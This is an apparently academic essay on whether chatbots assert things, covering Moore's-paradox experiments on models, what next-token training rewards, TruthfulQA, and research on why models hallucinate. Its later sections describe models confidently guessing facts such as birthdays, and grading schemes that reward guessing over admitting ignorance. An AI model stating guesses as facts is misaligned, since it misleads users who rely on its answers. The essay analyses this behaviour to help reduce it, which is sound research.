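Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take assertion by chatbots seriously. Chatbots remain in use partly because their output is informative often enough. People also distinguish between uses of a chatbot's words, so they count the same false sentence as an error in reply to a factual question but not in a short story. And chatbots often defend, explain or withdraw a claim when a user objects. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, suggesting that theories of assertion are too closely modelled on humans and that a more abstract notion would cover machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not supplied such a notion or shown that it would be better.

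Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call *proto-assertion*. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and she answers "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She understands some of what she says and responds to some corrections. Williams and Bayne think chatbots do something similar but fall short of assertion in different ways. A chatbot may grasp the word "dinosaur" better than a toddler does and still have nothing to gain or lose from being believed. Critics such as Green and Michel object that nobody can half-assert something, any more than they can half-promise it. If Williams and Bayne are right, the norms of assertion apply only in part to a model's sentences. Users could reasonably expect a model to have grounds for what it says and to accept correction, without blaming it for a falsehood as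 they would blame a person.

### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps the developer makes the assertion and the model delivers it. The philosopher Philip Nickel offers the analogy of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. If a chatbot's sentences are the developer's assertions, whether they are proper depends on the developer's evidence. This account works for a police department that lets software issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every one. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company has read the answer that a user receives. The company may know that the model answers 95% of such questions correctly, but that is statistical evidence about many answers, so the company is in much the same position as the friend who knows only the odds of the lottery.

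Williams and Bayne report a further difficulty for the proxy view, raised by Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script is only a channel for another person's assertion. A spokesman with more freedom makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, and needs the same abilities as any other speaker. A chatbot resembles the spokesman because it composes its own sentences, so defenders of the proxy view still have to explain those abilities. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also finds that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for what the chatbots say. He concludes that either these machines do not speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

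Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots do not speak. He holds that their output is literally meaningless and that users treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Users can still learn about the world from it, much as they learn from a scientific instrument. On this view, no sentence from a chatbot is, strictly speaking, properly or improperly asserted, although it may be proper or improper within the make-believe.

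### Whether the question about training survives

Even if models assert nothing, it makes sense to ask whether training favours true sentences, because a sentence can be true when nobody has asserted it. Assertibility needs more care because it depends on a speaker and her evidence. When a trainee drafts a letter for a doctor to sign, the draft is not yet anyone's assertion, but a good trainee writes only what the doctor could properly say given the patient's file. Similarly, one can ask whether a training objective gives its best scores to sentences that a speaker with the model's evidence would be entitled to assert. That evidence includes what the model has retained from its corpus and what the user has given it.

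Sincerity is harder to apply to a model, because a norm of believing what one asserts doesn't apply to something that has no beliefs. Part of Lackey's rule is also harder to apply. As *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states it, an assertion must be based at least partly on the fact that it is reasonable to believe. It therefore matters whether the trainee consulted the file or guessed. For a model, it matters what inside it produced the sentence, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

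Butlin and Viebahn hold that whether a model's sentences have the function of describing the world depends on how its developers trained it. On their account, we therefore have to find out what a model's training rewards before we can tell whether it asserts anything.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. A student who pads out an essay on a book he has not read may write several true sentences, but he does not write them because they are true.

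Their main argument is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, these presumably match its design, which is to produce a likely continuation of a text. True continuations may often be likelier than false ones, but the student's essay also contains truths. They call such output "soft" bullshit. More tentatively, they suggest that by presenting itself as an ordinary conversational partner, ChatGPT may also produce "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about what the speaker is trying to do.

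The claim that a model has no intentions doesn't establish whether its answers depend on the truth, which is what users need to know. A thermometer has no intentions either, but its makers designed it to track the temperature, and it usually does. The rest of the argument is about design, and it describes next-token training fairly well. It does not automatically extend to a model whose developers have also trained it on answers that a program checked for correctness.

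In a published reply, *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) accepts that models can bullshit, by which she means answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But a model with suitable guardrails need not do this, so the tendency depends on how the particular model works, as it does with people. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the charge more thoroughly. He argues that it has implausible implications and that philosophers need a better account of what it is for a language model to have a function. Fisher's reply is more useful here because researchers could test her version of the charge on one model at a time.

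### Moore's paradox as a test

If models can satisfy a norm of assertion to some degree, have they learned one? In 1942 the British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it may well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Asserting it is absurd because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The absurdity comes from asserting the sentence, so it disappears when someone merely reads the words aloud.

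Zheng and colleagues used this to test Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They selected 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and gave each statement three alternative endings. Adding "but I don't believe that" made a Moorean sentence, adding "but that's okay" made a coherent one, and adding "but it isn't" made a contradiction. The models had to judge whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not make the models accept them more often overall, so the models had not just memorised one form of words.

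In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add her own comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is only reading the first half from the worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points the classroom setting added to acceptance when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering and when they did not.

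| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent, read aloud | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The controls matter because a classroom setting might make any strange remark more acceptable. The setting made little difference to the sentence about Robin's turn, which she was not reading from the worksheet. So for most models, the judgement depended on whether Robin was asserting the words.

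Zheng and colleagues tested which norm the models associate with speakers by describing 12 situations and asking the models how likely a character named Robin was to say each of four things. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it frightens her and she believes that it is not safe. She may say that it is safe under a justification norm, but only that it is not safe under a belief norm. Nearly all the models, with or without reasoning, treated "It is not safe" as something she might say. Across the situations, the answers from Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku fitted the belief norm best, while those from the K2 models fitted both norms equally well when the models reasoned.

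This is weaker evidence about norms than it may appear, because the models rated how *likely* Robin was to say something, not whether Robin was entitled to say it. People usually say what they believe, so a model could give these answers by predicting speech accurately, without treating unsupported belief as a proper basis for assertion.

The researchers then reversed the task. They told the models what Robin had said and asked which situation she was likely to be in. For a listener who reasons about the speaker, the two sets of answers should be related by

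P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing her say it should rule that situation out, however common the situation is. The models often failed to rule such situations out. Most of them had said that Robin would not say the Moorean sentence about the skywalk, but when told that she had said it, they treated the skywalk situation as a possible explanation. Of the situations in which a model said Robin would not say the sentence, the same model still considered between 2% and 34% possible, depending on the family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%.

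Some of this mismatch may come from the method, which counted small probabilities as zero. Suppose a model gives Robin a 3% chance of saying the Moorean sentence in each of five situations and a 10% chance when she is reading aloud. A 5% cut-off would treat her as never saying it in the first five. But if these six situations were the only ones and equally common, a consistent listener who heard the sentence would give each of the five a probability of 0.03 / 0.25, or 12%, which is above the cut-off. Zheng and colleagues didn't give people the same pair of tasks, so it isn't clear how consistent a human would be.

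The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were not working from Robin's situation. Without context, 70% of the explanations rejected the Moorean sentence by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When context made the sentence acceptable, most explanations relied on another reading of it, such as treating the first half as a report of Robin's notes. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was entitled to say. In the skywalk case, the context was meant to make the sentence acceptable, but Claude Haiku cited the rule every time and based its verdict on it about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

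Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know which sentences are paradoxical but have not learned a rule that speakers must follow. The reading-aloud result shows that what the models learned covers what Robin is doing as well as her words. But philosophers have written about that exception too, so a model could have picked it up from the same texts as the paradox. And every question in the study was about Robin. A model that had learned a norm of assertion as a speaker would apply it to its own answers and hold back claims it had no grounds for, even ones that would sound natural.

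## What does next-token training reward?

Next-token training rewards a model only for predicting what writers wrote, not for withholding a claim that would sound natural. A short calculation shows which model would score best.

### The best possible score

Take any context, such as the first half of a sentence. Let p(x) be the proportion of times that writers continue this context with the token x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. If the next token turns out to be x, the model's loss is −log q(x). This is zero if the model gave x a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. The average loss in this context is

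−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x). The term −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable writers are in this context. It does not contain q, so training cannot reduce it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model, which is zero if q(x) equals p(x) for every token and positive otherwise. The best model therefore gives each token the probability that writers use it in that context.

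The same holds for whole documents, because multiplying the token probabilities gives the document's probability. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) write the expected loss as H(D) + KL, where D is a distribution such as random files from the internet, and note that no model can get below H(D). *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the distribution that the model has to match the "ground truth", but uses the term for the distribution of the next words that humans write.

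Making models larger and giving them more text brings them closer to this target without changing it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the losses of many models with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is here the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. That leaves E, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

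These formulas contain no term for truth, and researchers have predicted how fast models learn without one, at least in small experiments. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics of a corpus to predict how quickly the loss falls as the amount of training data grows. One is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the other is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions matched the measured losses both for Wikipedia articles and for short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made up.

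Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what is asserted in a given context. This is often both assertible and true, but it doesn't have to be either.

### One fact in two kinds of document

Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus each contain a claim about how much of their brains people use. The correct claim is "all", and the popular myth is "10%". Of these documents, 400 resemble encyclopedia entries, and 95% of them contain the correct claim. The other 600 are forum posts, and 30% of them contain it. That makes 380 + 180 = 560 correct claims. The table gives the ideal model's probability for the correct claim and its average loss in bits. For comparison, it also gives the loss of a model that assigns the correct claim a probability of 0.99 in both kinds of document.

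| What the context reveals | Ideal probability of "all" | Loss of the ideal model | Loss at 0.99 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia-like document | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| A forum post | 0.30 | 0.88 | 4.66 |
| Nothing about the source | 0.56 | 0.99 | 2.93 |

A model that can tell the two kinds of document apart has an average loss of 0.64 bits if it matches how often each claim appears in each kind. The model that nearly always predicts the true claim has an average loss of 2.93 bits, mostly because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the false claim, which appears in 420 forum posts. The probability of the true claim that minimises loss is 0.95, 0.30 or 0.56 depending on the context, even though the amount of their brains that people use doesn't change.

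The ideal model does not follow what is assertible either. Someone who had read all 1,000 documents and knew that encyclopedias check their facts would be entitled to assert the correct version on the forum too. The best-scoring model gives that version a probability of 0.30 there, whatever the rest of the corpus would justify. The best model of these 1,000 documents would also stay the same if neuroscientists discovered that "10%" had been right all along.

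Real models use clues about the source in a similar way. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on documents that began with the name of the website they came from. They then tested it on the same common-sense questions with different names in front. The model answered 60.9% of the questions correctly with the name of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no name. A model trained on the same documents without the names scored almost the same with or without a name in front of the questions, so the effect depends on training with the names.

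Clues about who wrote a text make it easier to predict. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that adding a document's web address improved predictions from the start of training, while adding a score for its educational quality made no noticeable difference. Perhaps the model could already infer the quality from the text, but the result is what one would expect if prediction depends more on knowing who is writing than on knowing how good the writing is.

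### Predicting the author

A model can infer what kind of author wrote a document even if the document does not begin with its source. Andreas demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) with an artificial encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements from a single author, without identifying the author's type.

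The trained model's articles contradicted each other, as the originals did, but each article usually reflected a single outlook. About a third of the articles fitted the first kind of author, a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only an author who believed everything. After five statements, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the model's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the output matched that author's beliefs.

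Nothing in this experiment depended on which statements were true. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about a disputed statement. It represents beliefs only as those of the author it is imitating. Whether a model might also learn to represent truth as a by-product is a separate question.

Fiction is a clearer case, because the expected sentence can be false without anyone having made a mistake. In a detective story set in Victorian London, "Sherlock Holmes lived at" should lead to 221B Baker Street, although no such person lived there. Next-token training scores that sentence the same way as a line from a census. This causes errors when a model treats a factual question as part of a story. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with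 the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

### Are better predictors less truthful?

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models repeat such falsehoods. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them first. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet.

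Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the prompt asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models had learned their training text better, including its superstitions.

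The researchers had selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which would lower its score whatever the cause of its errors. But larger models also did worse in a family that the researchers had not used to select questions. When they changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but removing the misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones. Small models also gained from saying little, because an empty answer counts as truthful. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers.

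The trend did not last. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor Gopher but was trained on about four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions truthfully and Gopher 29.5%, which suggested that better modelling of text could by itself improve truthfulness. By January 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, larger models seemed to do better even among base models, though base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

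The multiple-choice scores warrant some caution. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues replaced that version with a two-choice one, but *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations, still help distinguish true answers from false ones. Models may not have relied much on such cues, since they scored about the same on both versions.

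The reversal is consistent with the calculation above, which did not imply that better predictors are less truthful. In the brain example, a model that learns to recognise its sources rises from 0.56 to 0.95 on encyclopedia-like text and falls to 0.30 on forum posts. Whether this looks like progress depends on which kind of text the test resembles. "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" could be a forum post or the headline of an article that debunks the idea, and a better model may recognise the headline. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so newer corpora may contain its answers.

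### When every problem has a right and a wrong answer

Next-token training may favour truth in a less direct way, through compression. Mazor and colleagues prove that a good next-token predictor is equivalent to a good compression program of a certain kind. A model can be turned into a code that stores documents using, on average, at most two bits more than the model's expected loss per document, measured in bits. Correct arithmetic follows from a few rules, whereas random mistakes have to be stored one at a time. A model might therefore learn the correct answers more easily than the mistakes, even from a corpus with equal numbers of both.

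Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one corpus the errors were random, so the wrong answer might be 2x + 11. In another they followed a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which always gives 2x + 5 here. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with every error that could have occurred:

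share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)].

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%. Later experiments used larger models and multiplication problems whose wrong answers were the correct product plus an offset. In some of these corpora, the model could learn to predict the offset from the last digit of a number in the problem.

| Errors in the corpus | Parameters | Share of the correct answer |
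|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One false rule for each type of problem | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5% to 48.8% |
| Random, larger model | 474 million | 54.9% |
| Predictable from one digit | 474 million | 43.4% |

The correct answer had a modest advantage over random errors and none over the main false rules. Making the error predictable moved the share from about 5 points above 50% to about 7 points below. The models did not necessarily switch to the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had nearly twice as much probability as the error that the digit picked out, and about a third of the total went to other errors. The models may only have become less confident in the correct answer, and Krestnikov's data cannot rule that out.

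An earlier version of the work made stronger claims because it compared the correct answer with only one error at a time. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, and the model gives half its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over the errors. The correct answer is then twelve times as likely as any single error, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the error in 87.4% of pairs, but the correct answer's share of the probability was only 59.0%.

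Krestnikov withdrew three claims as a result:

- *The preference for truth grows as the false system takes more information to describe.* Going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the proportion of pairs won from 47% to 79%. The share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
- *Consistent false rules beat the truth.* The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one had between 46.7% and 49.3%.
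- *The preference appears in models of every size.* Against random errors, the share was below 50% in all three models smaller than 86 million parameters. The smallest ones put a good deal of probability on answers that never occurred in the corpus, so their scores say little about preference either way.

When a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% in the largest of these models. This result remains unexplained, but it may mean that some consistent errors are harder to learn than others.

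The objective does not reward even the 59.0%. Half of the solutions in the corpus were wrong, so the best-scoring model would have given the correct ones exactly 50%. The extra nine points are a by-product of how these models learn, and they slightly worsen the model's score. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, models favored whichever rule was more common. They preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

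### How truth enters through the writers

These corpora were artificial, and their errors did not depend on facts about the world. What people write outside such experiments often does depend on the facts. Surveyors measure a mountain before an encyclopedia prints its height, so if the mountain had been taller, most encyclopedias would have printed a larger number. A model that imitates what people write will therefore reproduce many true statements, even though only the text affects its score.

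Owain Evans, who co-created TruthfulQA, adds in *How do LLMs give truthful answers* (2024) that models do more than imitate one person at a time. He suggests, as a simplified picture, that they take a kind of vote among the documents relevant to a question. Mistakes tend to cancel out, so the vote can be more accurate than most of the people who wrote the documents.

Whether mistakes cancel depends on how they are distributed. Suppose 30% of forum posts answer a question correctly and the other 70% are split evenly among seven different mistakes. The correct answer is the most common one, so a model that always outputs its most likely answer is right every time. If the other 70% all repeat the same myth, that model is wrong every time. In both cases, a model that matched the posts exactly would give the correct answer a probability of 0.30. Any gain in accuracy comes from choosing the most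 likely answer, a decision made after training about how to use the model. Krestnikov's models show the same pattern. When they had to produce their most likely answer, those with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems if their training text contained random errors and 35.5% if the errors were consistent.

Evans accepts that this kind of vote usually fails when people share a strong bias. The models he describes have also been trained further to be truthful, which gives more weight to reliable sources. Next-token training weights documents by how well they fit the context, so a question written in the style of a forum gets the kind of answer forum users give. It therefore rewards true answers when writers have access to the facts and either their mistakes are scattered or the context calls for a careful source. These conditions hold for most capital cities and school arithmetic,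 but not for the brain myth on a forum or the number of cats in London in 1586.

Careful writers mostly state what they have grounds for, which could support a similar case for assertibility, but the model doesn't have the writer's grounds. A vet who writes "Bella weighs 4.2 kg" has just weighed the cat. A model that continues a similar note about another cat scores best by spreading its probability over the usual weights of cats. When it generates text, it picks one of those weights and states it as precisely as the vet did, although it has no measurement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training would produce errors even if every document in the corpus were correct.

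## Why do models state things they do not know?

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Because the three dates were different, the model was probably not repeating someone else's mistake, as GPT-3 did with knuckle cracking, so the error needs another explanation.

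### Errors from an error-free corpus

Kalai and colleagues prove that a good predictor trained on a limited corpus should make some errors, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. A model that always wrote "I don't know" or only recited its training documents would make no errors, but it would predict new text badly. A model that matched the writers' probabilities exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large corpus. The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid.

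Suppose that all plausible texts divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and that the corpus comes from a source that produces only valid ones. A judging test takes half its items from that source and half at random from E. Any language model can sit this test. It accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The proportion of errors in what the model writes then satisfies

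error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the source and the model in how much of their output lies above the threshold.

The model can misclassify a text in two ways. If it accepts a false text, it writes that text with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects true texts, part of the source's output lies below the threshold. When δ is small, about the same share of the model's output lies there. There are only |V| true texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so very little of that share can be true and the rest must be false.

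For example, suppose the source produces true statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and the training sample covers 800 of them. The model has the names of the other 200, but birthdays follow no pattern, so its best strategy is to spread the probability for each person evenly over 365 dates. Each true statement about these 200 people then has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model wrongly classifies it as false. Such statements make up 20% of the source and therefore 10% of the test, and the model classifies everything else correctly. The bound gives 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

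The model could avoid these errors by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has seen. All of its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source's, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer imply any errors. But this model would assign zero probability to every document about the other 200 people, so its loss on them would be infinite.

Next-token training works against a large δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes if we scale the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together. If δ is not zero, some such rescaling lowers the loss, and training should find it if the model is flexible enough. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches the proportion of rainy days.

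In this example, next-token training conflicts with the norms of assertion. A speaker with no information about 200 birthdays should not state them, but a model that follows this rule predicts the text worse than one that guesses.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training corpus, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate them. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and five of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is then about 5%. Similarly, the proportion of training facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the *singleton rate*, estimates how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its corpus. Even if the model has learned these facts perfectly well, they indicate how many others its corpus lacks.

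If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact result applies to facts that follow no pattern, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, a singleton rate of 20% gives a bound of 18.0%. With only one million, the bound falls to 7.7%, so the simple version is safe only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the estimate is about right as well as being a minimum.

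Nearly every country's capital appears in a corpus many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not make errors unavoidable. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. But they have often invented references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because authors and publishers repeat real references in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

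A model can also go wrong because its design doesn't suit the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. More reasoning can correct this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday missing from the corpus.

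### Must every model hallucinate?

The inequality holds for any model, but it forces errors only where δ is small, as it should be in a base model. Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they don't know something, and a good predictor learns to write it at about the same rate, which doesn't depend on what the model has seen.

A simple program can avoid hallucinations altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Since a model can likewise abstain when it is uncertain, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

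Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a different proof that hallucination is inevitable. They number the models and the inputs, then construct an answer key that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model therefore differs from the key on at least one input. But a model that outputs "I don't know" also differs from the key, so the proof counts abstaining as a hallucination. The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model could abstain on some questions and never state a falsehood.

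### Why guessing wins

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of grading answers discourages it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer.

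They also examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how this can mislead developers choosing between models. They gave two OpenAI models from 2025 SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated it with an instruction that only right answers would earn credit.

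| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, even though o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini also guessed, it overtook o4-mini, but only about one in ten of its additional answers was right. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer, and this had lowered its score on the standard measure of accuracy.

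Tests affect a model only through the choices developers make, so training on graded answers is a more direct cause. This training often rewards answers by the same right-or-wrong rule, so it raises the probability of lucky guesses but never the probability of an honest "I don't know".

### A price for wrong answers

Many human exams have discouraged guessing by subtracting marks for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile if

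p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t, the confidence threshold. The table gives the average score for answering with three different chances of being right. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.)

| Threshold t | Penalty | Score at p = 0.6 | Score at p = 0.8 | Score at p = 0.95 |
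|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

A scheme that gives t points for "I don't know" and none for an error produces the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues want each question to include its scoring scheme, whichever form it takes, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when mistakes have serious consequences.

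In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the version with credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The experiment put the reward only in the instructions, so it doesn't show how well models would learn to abstain if developers trained them on the same reward.

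The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% when the question did not state the scoring scheme, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

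### Does a threshold amount to entitlement?

With right-or-wrong grading, the best policy is to state the most likely answer, however unlikely it is. Adding a penalty for wrong answers turns the grading scheme into a rule about when one may assert something. Each mark still depends on what is true, so the owner of the stolen cat would lose points for saying that she has a cat at home, although she followed the best policy open to her. But the policy that earns the most marks over many questions depends on the speaker's evidence. Graded answers with a suitable penalty therefore come much closer to rewarding what is assertible than next-token training does.

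But a high probability may not be enough to make a statement assertible. The disputed claim that a lottery ticket has lost, made on the odds alone, would pass every threshold in the table. Models can reach high probabilities in a similar way. Suppose that "no" is the right answer to 95% of the questions in a test that begin "Is it true that". A model that has learned only this pattern can answer such a question about a medicine with a 95% chance of being right, which passes the threshold of 0.9, without any evidence about the medicine. Its answer would break a rule that assertions must rest on good grounds, but the grading scheme has no way to penalize it for that.

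Another difficulty is that no single threshold suits every setting, as the cook found with the guest who has a deadly allergy to cheese. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model does less harm by inventing the meaning of an acronym than by inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. Stating the threshold in the question works for exams, but users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so the model has to judge how much harm a mistake would do.

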